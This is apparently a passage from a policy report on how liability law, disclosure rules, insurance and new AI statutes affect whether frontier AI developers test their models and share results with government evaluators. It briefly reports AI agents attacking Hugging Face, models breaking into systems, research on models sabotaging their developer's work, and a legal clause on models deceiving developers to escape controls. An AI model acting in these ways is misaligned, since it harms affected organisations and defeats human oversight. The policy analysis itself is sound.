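The last row matters for frontier models. If the possible harm is $50 billion, even a developer that hasn't tested its model has to buy the fix to avoid being negligent. Testing then saves it money nine times out of ten by showing that the model doesn't need the fix. So a rule that excuses ignorance discourages testing mainly when an untested model looks fairly safe. If new models are widely expected to be dangerous, a developer has more to gain from a test that clears its model.

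Courts can also encourage too much testing. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell as finding that the incentive to test is excessive when courts assume every company has tested, even if the test wasn't worth its cost. Suppose the test costs $5 million and the fix removes half the danger. A developer expects to spend $8 million if it tests and to pay $10 million in damages if it doesn't, so it tests. Victims still bear $5 million of expected harm that the fix didn't prevent, so the total expected cost to society is $13 million with the test and $10 million without it.

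American courts generally ask what a company knew or should have known, which gives developers a reason to test. But a plaintiff who sues a developer that never tested has to prove what the test would have shown. If plaintiffs manage this less than 40% of the time, not testing has an expected cost of less than $4 million and is again the cheaper choice. Plaintiffs could probably succeed more often than that when the missing test is a standard one that every rival runs, but proof would be much harder for a new kind of danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

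Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. Testing is a financial risk for a company because it may reveal the need for an expensive fix, while a company that stays ignorant and buys insurance pays a predictable premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may prefer the premium, even under strict liability. They also show that an insurer can remove this problem by offering a rebate to policyholders who learn that their activity is dangerous and pay for extra precautions.

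The largest developers probably don't mind gambles of this size. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a one in ten chance of a $30 million bill shouldn't deter it from testing. The more serious problem is that the analysis assumes a company can pay for all the harm it causes. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, so liability gives developers too little reason to look for the worst dangers.

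### Can forced disclosure reduce testing?

A law that made developers publish their test results might not leave the public better informed, because companies that can't hide bad results have less reason to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

In their model, each company doesn't initially know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested. Companies can therefore keep bad results quiet, whereas in the Grossman–Milgrom argument customers' suspicion pushes them to disclose.

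Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns $140 million if it publishes a good result and $80 million if it publishes a bad one, and that the two are equally likely. If the law requires disclosure, customers know that a silent developer has no result, and that developer earns $100 million. A developer that tests earns $110 million on average before the cost of the test, so it would pay at most $10 million for one.

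If silence is allowed, a silent developer earns a little less, say $95 million, because customers suspect that some silent companies are hiding something. A developer that tests earns $140 million half the time and $95 million the other half, or $117.5 million on average, so the test is worth $22.5 million to it. The developer would run a test costing $15 million only if it could hide a bad result.

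Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either forced or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Forced disclosure tells customers more of what companies learn from testing, but it leads companies to test less. Companies may test too little under either rule, because customers get much of the benefit. In one simple case of forced disclosure with a straight-line demand curve, the company gains exactly half of what society gains from the information.

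The paper finds the same trade-off under negligence law. A company that takes reasonable care isn't liable for the harm that remains, so its customers bear that harm and want to know about it. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't care how dangerous the product is, so the company gains nothing by hiding a bad result from them. It still has a reason to test, because it pays for the harm and can use the results to set its prices.

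Strict liability can even give a company a reason to publish its product's risks. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when customers can protect themselves, the company benefits if those customers know what to guard against. A developer that had to pay for break-ins by its model would want software owners to fix their systems before the release. Anthropic did something similar without being strictly liable when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing.

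The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that customers suffer the harm and that courts compensate them in full. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, and the developer might not be able to pay them. The model also leaves out government evaluators, who can find things the developer missed. But the concern about forced disclosure probably still applies. A developer that had to publish every result could still choose easy tests, or avoid trying hard to draw out an AI system's most dangerous abilities.

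Polinsky and Shavell say that requiring tests as well as disclosure would work if regulators knew enough to specify the right tests, but they give examples of federal rules that left out relevant ones. Bicycle manufacturers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic. Regulators would find it much harder to list the right tests for an AI model whose abilities nobody fully understands.

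### Do juries punish companies for studying a risk?

These theories assume that courts apply the law correctly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers were severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi traced the award partly to GM's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. In 1973 a GM engineer had estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

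In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether this was typical by giving accounts of car accidents to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. The accounts differed in whether and how the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the injuries it would prevent. Respondents awarded punitive damages more often against companies that had made the comparison. Companies that put a higher value on human life faced larger awards, apparently because respondents used that value as a starting point for setting the damages.

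In two more experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002), mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the trial evidence presented that analysis. Clear legal instructions didn't solve the problem, because the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that people's mistakes were worst when a harm was very unlikely but very large, as many feared AI harms are. State judges made fewer errors.

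Suppose a test shows that a model has a 0.5% chance of causing the $5 billion harm. The expected harm is $25 million, so a court that followed the Hand formula wouldn't require a $30 million fix. If a jury still awarded $5 billion in compensation and another $5 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of releasing the model without the fix would be $50 million. The developer would do better to buy an inefficient fix or never run the test.

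Mock jurors differ from real ones because they read short summaries and know that nobody will have to pay. Group discussion doesn't obviously correct their mistakes, though. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book covering some twenty experiments, in which deliberation made awards larger and more variable. But actual punitive damages are rare. Plaintiffs received them in only about 5% of the state civil trials they won in 2005, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

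Jurors in the experiments punished companies for comparing money with lives, which doesn't show that they dislike testing itself. A developer's estimate of how often its model helps with a weapon makes no such comparison. The experiments therefore give a developer a strong reason to avoid writing a memo that argues a two-week delay would cost more than the expected deaths, but a much weaker reason to avoid the test.

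Such an analysis can hurt a company even if it was written for the government. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought Viscusi's result unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's Pinto, when the public learned of a Ford analysis that rejected an $11 safety change. That analysis became the most notorious document in the affair, although the legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, and that it concerned fuel leaks when any American car rolled over, rather than the Pinto's rear-end collisions.

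### What happened in other industries?

Environmental law provides the closest evidence on whether companies will report bad news to a government. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also more likely if they had immunity for what they reported. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

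Companies that reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency may have left out the worst ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with ones that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and were more likely to involve missing paperwork than excess pollution. AI developers could similarly report a flaw they can patch in a day but keep quiet about one that threatens a launch.

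Polluters and AI developers both know far more than the government about their own operations. But a polluter who comes forward reports a violation that an inspector might find anyway. A model's dangerous ability usually breaks no law, so the government has no fine to waive in return for disclosure. Evaluators may also never learn of the ability if the developer doesn't send them the model.

American aviation has relied on limited protection for honest reporting since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program, and NASA took it over in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess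 mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

NASA removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate or criminal, did not lead to an accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The program has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how many of those pilots would have reported without the protection. The protection doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing the airline.

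AI developers would find it much harder than pilots do to report anonymously, since only a few companies make frontier models and a description of the model would often identify the company. The division of roles in aviation, where NASA collects safety reports and the FAA enforces the rules, is more relevant. CAISI doesn't regulate AI, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export restrictions that took two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer may reasonably worry that what it tells CAISI will reach the officials who can impose such restrictions again.

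Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether admitting mistakes increases lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system adopted a policy of telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Average costs also fell. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period, so the policy may not have caused all of the decline.

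A later, better-designed study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs were better at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. This is fairly good evidence that openness needn't be financially ruinous, but weaker evidence that it saves money.

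A narrower legal change had worse results. Many states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of a malpractice trial. In *Sorry Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied eight years of claims against 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for physicians who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for surgeons. This is probably because a patient who learns of an error from an apology can then look for other evidence of it.

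Hospitals can settle with one patient at a time, often before anyone sues. An AI developer that disclosed a serious failure might face thousands of claims at once from people it has never dealt with. The Massachusetts results are therefore encouraging about ordinary product failures, such as harmful advice to a user, but are much weaker evidence about cases where a model helps someone attack strangers.

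### Laws that punish silence

Several areas of American law make it costly to keep a known danger secret. Under product liability law, a company can be liable if it didn't give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger, and ignorance is often a poor defense. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker's lawsuit over asbestosis and cancer, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. If courts held AI developers to that standard, a developer could be liable for dangers it should have known about, which could make testing cheaper than staying ignorant.

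Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product for this purpose. A warning also helps only people who can act on it. A developer can tell parents that a chatbot may be unsafe for a depressed teenager, or tell a hospital that an agent sometimes deletes files. But a warning to users won't stop criminals from using a model to plan attacks.

Consumer-protection law, which Florida is using against OpenAI, has a more mixed effect because it mainly punishes misleading statements, including those that mislead by leaving something out. A company that makes no safety claims faces less legal risk, so this law encourages companies to be accurate but also to say less.

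Securities law puts more pressure on companies to disclose, at least when they first sell shares to the public. Before the sale, a company has to describe the main risks to investors in a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it should have included. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. If investors had bought $50 billion of shares and the price fell by a tenth when a hidden danger became public, their claims could reach $5 billion, as much as the whole harm in the earlier example.

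Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, shows how much this law can lead a developer to write. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of them. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before it went public.

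Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reported. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Few companies would include such warnings in their advertising. Anthropic added more text on AI safety in an amended filing in early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

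But a company can list many risks without fully reporting its test results. Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves, since an investor who read the warning can't easily claim to have been misled. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with its models' behavior as ordinary business issues. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The law is meant to protect investors, so the filing has to include a danger to other people only if it might also cost investors money.

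Courts can punish a company for describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet for months. Investors sued its parent company, Alphabet, which had told them that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court let much of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer whose models have already broken into other companies' systems would be unwise to tell investors only that this might happen.

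The pressure is weaker once a company's shares are trading. Investors who sue under the main antifraud rule must prove that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use that rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over pure silence. They can still sue a developer over a statement that is misleading because of what it leaves out.

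### Have lawyers changed what AI developers do?

There is very little direct evidence. No public document shows a lawyer stopping a dangerous-capability test of a frontier model, or advising a developer to withhold a result from CAISI or AISI. But lawyers' advice is normally privileged, so such evidence would be hard to find even if lawyers often did these things.

Two companies that develop frontier models have changed how they write about other sensitive subjects. One is Google, which owns Google DeepMind. Fearing antitrust cases, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default and trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, criticized its efforts to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants".

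Meta's handling of its own research is a closer parallel to safety testing. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported whistleblowers' claims that Meta's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research into risks to young people in virtual reality. Company documents suggested that researchers could protect sensitive work by involving lawyers or describing their findings less directly. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since 2022. The next month, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers, and held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the messages containing that advice.

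OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed more after being sued. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family filed its lawsuit, the company published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, a figure plaintiffs' lawyers could use against it. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The lawsuit may have prompted these steps, but so may bad publicity and a federal inquiry that began in September.

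Developers also still publish frank accounts of what their models might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examined whether the company's models might sabotage its work, and included findings from before the models' release. OpenAI described its agents' attack on Hugging Face in detail, even though lawsuits were an obvious possibility. Fear of liability hasn't stopped either company from publishing, but not all of this openness is voluntary, because California law now requires some publication about catastrophic risks.

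### Will developers look harder or look away?

One argument that liability rewards testing is that a frontier developer can't plausibly remain ignorant of what its model can do. It has to measure a model's abilities in order to sell it, and its rivals run many of the same safety tests, so a plaintiff could often show what a missing test would have found. As models become more dangerous, courts will also expect more precautions from a developer that hasn't tested, which makes a test that rules out a danger more useful. The threat of a lawsuit would then give developers another reason to invite CAISI or AISI to test a model, because the findings arrive while the developer can still fix it.

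The opposite case has support from older industries. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that manufacturers had good reason not to study the long-term effects of their toxic products. Victims had to prove that a product had made them ill, and without the manufacturer's research they often couldn't. A victim of an AI-assisted attack might have the same difficulty if the developer had never measured how much its model helps an attacker.

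Companies can also keep testing while writing less down. In 2008 General Motors told employees to avoid 69 words, including "defect" and "safety", in their reports on vehicle problems. An investigation of its faulty ignition switches, which caused at least 124 deaths, later found that some staff took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. Such habits make a company less able to recognize a danger, because engineers who join a project later may have no record of earlier warnings.

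Large AI developers seem much more likely to follow General Motors' example than to stop testing. They need the tests for other reasons, but can do without a memo in which a safety researcher argues against a launch. Government evaluators could lose a lot from this caution, because they might still get the model and its test scores but not the developer's frank internal judgment about which scores are worrying.

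Liability gives developers good reason to look for flaws they can repair, but very little reason to look for dangers that would force them to give up the model. In the original example, testing was cheaper than not testing as long as plaintiffs could prove their case more than 40% of the time. Suppose instead that nobody knows how to fix the danger, and the developer's only safe response to a bad result is to cancel the release, at a cost of $80 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $9 million, and is cheaper than not testing only if plaintiffs succeed more than 90% of the time. They would rarely succeed that often, especially since courts seldom ask whether a company should have released a product at all.

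## Which rules would make sharing last?

Lawmakers could give developers more reason to look for dangers that could delay or stop a launch. They could require tests, protect developers that share the results, or make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. So far they have mostly required developers to publish documents about risk.

### What does the law require in December 2026?

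California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every quarter.

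SB 53 doesn't require a developer to let the government or anyone else test a model, and it sets no minimum standard for a framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that a company could legally say it does almost nothing about a risk, and could drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

New York's legislature at first went further. According to ARI, its RAISE Act would have required reasonable safeguards and stopped companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found this pattern across the states, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that mirror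 industry practice becoming law.

Illinois went a little further in July 2026. Its SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the first such mandate in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audits check whether companies meet their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company that promised little could pass. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer would find it hard to avoid all three laws.

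The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compulsory government testing. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. If the Commission suspects a serious risk, or can't tell from documents whether a developer has complied, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, but it doesn't routinely test models before release. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

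The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Most leading developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories normally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send the Commission a detailed report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary. The report has to cover how they use the model internally, as Charnock and colleagues note.

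| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Government test before release | No | No | No | Not routinely, but the Commission can demand access |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes how it uses them | Developer describes how it uses them | Yearly audit | Normally required for signatories |
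| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws define incidents so narrowly that they might not have covered the Hugging Face hack. California and Illinois require developers to report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the hack. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a clause about models that deceive their developers to escape controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

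American fines are also very small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. An EU fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

No federal law requires developers to do any of this. Representative Lori Trahan said there was "no federal law on the books" governing how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress hasn't agreed on a bill that would override them.

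Several proposals would make sharing last. In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a House bill that would have blocked state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two produced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override of state law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports but keep generally applicable laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those probably include negligence law. In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and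 override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### More money for voluntary testing

The simplest option is to keep testing voluntary and give evaluators more money. With more staff, they could finish sooner, which would reduce the developer's largest cost, delay. In the earlier invented example, halving the cost of delay turned a full test of a dangerous model from a $50 million loss into a $30 million gain.

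But the developer would still decide how much to share. In the same example, a shallow test was worth $100 million, so faster testing would make a full test affordable but not the developer's best choice. The public would also learn nothing more unless the money came with a duty to publish.

As customers, governments can put more pressure on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defense. The paper acknowledges that this requirement wouldn't apply to developers that don't sell to governments.

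### Confidentiality for results given to government

Lawmakers could guarantee that officials won't release what developers tell them. The FRONTIER Act would exempt outside assessments of the largest developers from public-records requests. Existing exemptions probably cover most of this material, so a new law would mainly make the protection more certain. Plaintiffs could still demand the developer's own copy.

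Confidentiality should make developers a little more willing to talk to the government, but it has little effect on whether they test. Its main weakness is that the public could learn even less than it does now. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers one solution. A developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days and justify its redactions. Federal and state officials could ask for a review if they thought the developer had redacted too much.

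Developers may worry less about the public seeing their test results than about the officials who control export rules seeing them. A confidentiality law could limit which agencies see the results and what they may use them for, but officials who learned of a real danger this way would be reluctant to ignore it, even if the law barred them from using the results.

### A privilege against use in lawsuits

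A stronger rule would also keep the results out of court. Developers would then have less reason to avoid recording bad findings and less to lose by showing them to evaluators.

This would probably do less for sharing than it seems. In the invented example, legal exposure accounted for $60 million of the cost of a full test. Removing all of that exposure would turn the full test's $50 million loss into a $10 million gain. But the value of a shallow test would also rise, from $100 million to $120 million, so the developer would still prefer the shallow test.

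A broad privilege could also deny victims the best evidence that a company knew its model was dangerous. A company that expects to keep such evidence from a jury has less reason to fix the problem.

### A safe harbor for developers that test and fix

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. In 2018, Ohio adopted one for data breaches. A company that follows a recognized cybersecurity standard can cite this as a defense when customers sue it over poor security. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that give evaluators full access and fix what they find.

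This is the only kind of legal protection that could reward a full test more than a shallow one. But a developer that has met the conditions has little reason to do more. Suppose it has fixed everything the evaluators found, and its own engineers then discover a $20 million fix that would prevent another $50 million of expected harm. Ordinary negligence law would consider it careless not to make the fix. Under a full safe harbor, the developer could leave the danger in place and owe no damages. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having courts presume the developer was careful unless plaintiffs prove otherwise.

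Brundage and colleagues are wary of shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions couldn't plausibly have prevented. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues do recommend would protect auditors and safety researchers. An auditor has far less money than a developer, so it may refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers may also fear that a developer will close their accounts for attacking its safeguards. The safe harbor would protect both groups from lawsuits and account closures if they test in good faith under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Anyone claiming protection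 would have to show they had met these conditions. Developers could promise much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

The FRONTIER Act would protect its private auditors more broadly. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A careless auditor could lose its license but would owe victims nothing, so it would have less reason to be thorough.

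### Mandatory testing

A law could require developers to submit their models for testing and could specify how long evaluators have, what access they get, and whether they receive a version with reduced safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the strictest form, a "release gate", in which regulators authorize a high-risk model only after independent tests. It suggests that governments encourage compliance by allowing only companies that accept oversight to access large numbers of advanced chips.

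A mandate would address the race problem most directly, because no developer would lose customers to a rival that released an untested model. It would also rule out shallow tests, which voluntary programs can't prevent.

The FRONTIER Act would require something close to this, but with private auditors instead of CAISI. Its strictest rules would cover developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would report at least every six months and also examine internal models. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

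The six-month schedule isn't tied to releases, so a developer could launch a model between two reports, though officials could order an extra assessment after a major change. The fines are also low, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company that stood to lose $250 million from a two-week delay might prefer to pay $14 million in fines, although a court could order it to comply.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

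Strict liability removes the advantage a company gets from staying ignorant and makes candor less risky. Victims don't have to prove what the company knew, so a frank test report adds less to their case, though it could still lead to punitive damages.

Strict liability works only up to the amount a company can pay. A law could therefore require insurance, and an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price. For the $5 billion harm in the earlier example, it would charge roughly $10 million plus its own costs for an untested model with a 0.2% risk, and $100 million if a test showed a 2% risk. A $30 million fix would then save the company more than it cost. Unlike a government evaluator, the insurer would have money at stake in the quality of the test.

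American nuclear plants work under a similar rule. Their operators must carry insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount. A frontier AI catastrophe could cost far more, and insurers have almost no past losses to estimate its probability from. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits operational failures in the use of AI better than the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, so that companies know which risks they bear themselves.

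| Option | Effect on testing | Telling the government | Telling the public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money, still voluntary | Faster and better tests | Somewhat more | No change unless funding requires it | Developers can still choose shallow tests |
| Confidentiality | Little | Somewhat more | Less, unless a summary is compulsory | Doesn't stop lawsuits or action by other officials |
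| Privilege | Somewhat more | More | Less | Can hide a known danger from victims |
| Safe harbor | More, if the conditions are demanding | More | Depends on the conditions | Developers may do only the minimum |
| Mandatory testing | Much more, if the law sets time and access | Compulsory | Depends on the law | Rules can become outdated or too weak |
| Strict liability and insurance | More for harms the company or insurer can pay for | Little direct effect | More where it helps people avoid harm | Fails for the largest harms |

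### How can a law protect candor without hiding a danger?

Suppose evaluators tell a developer that its filters fail against a particular attack. The developer then has test logs, the evaluators' report and its staff's emails about what to do. If a law protected all of these, a company could hide almost any damaging document by sending it to the government.

American law on other kinds of accident often protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. People suing over a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can keep confidential the analyses of medical errors they prepare for special safety organizations, but the patient's medical record stays available.

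A similar rule for AI could protect the evaluators' opinions and the developer's frank replies to them. Prompts, answers, scores, logs and any internal memos the developer wrote for its own purposes would remain open to discovery. Victims might lose less from this rule than in other industries, because their experts could repeat the test on an exact copy of the model. This would require the developer to keep the weights and the court to arrange secure access.

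Repeating the test can't show what the company knew before the harm happened, and that knowledge matters a great deal for punitive damages. A fair rule would therefore also leave unprotected the fact that evaluators reported a serious danger, the date of the report, and who at the company received it.

Even a report-only privilege could weaken the incentive to fix a danger. In the earlier example, a bad test result shows a 2% risk of a $5 billion harm, which a $30 million fix would remove. The developer's choice depends on how likely victims are to win if the harm happens:

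| Rule | Victims' chance of winning (invented) | Expected cost of leaving the danger | Does the developer buy the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privilege | 90% | $90 million | Yes |
| Report protected, facts available | 60% | $60 million | Yes |
| Report and facts protected | 20% | $20 million | No |
| Any protection that lapses if the danger remains | 90% | $90 million | Yes |

If the fix cost $70 million, even the report-only privilege would lead the developer to leave the danger in place. A lapse clause prevents this because the developer keeps its protection only if it acts.

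The FRONTIER Act creates no such privilege, but its deadlines show how a lapse clause could work. After a bad assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the auditor, who would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate. The government would receive both statements within 30 days of the original report. A privilege could follow the same timetable and end if the auditor found the response inadequate, or if the developer released the model without fixing the danger. If nobody knew how to fix the danger, the developer could then keep the privilege only by holding the model back, which is the decision ordinary negligence law does least to encourage.

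Such a clause would put pressure on whoever decides whether a finding is serious. A developer would want the evaluators to call a finding minor, and a private auditor it pays might agree. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer's fees, but their superiors may have political reasons to play a finding down. A judge could review disputed cases in private, though usually only after someone had sued.

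A lapse clause also protects developers least when they are most reluctant to share, which is after they find a danger they can't fix. This is hard to avoid because victims most need the evidence in those same cases. A narrow privilege with a lapse clause is therefore a reasonable addition to a testing law, but a poor substitute for one.

### Who wants a testing law?

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. By August 2026 its government still hadn't announced mandatory testing, eWeek reported. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek noted that a law would have to specify whether evaluators test only a model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The incidents of July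 2026 all involved models that could act on computer systems, so a law that required testing only the model would miss much of the danger.

A British law would also have limited reach. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations. The law would have helped in that case only if it covered Fable 5.1, the public version with the same weights. Such a law could still give AISI some of the bargaining power it lacked in September, because a developer that refused a test would risk losing British customers.

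Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed some of the strictest rules in the US. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

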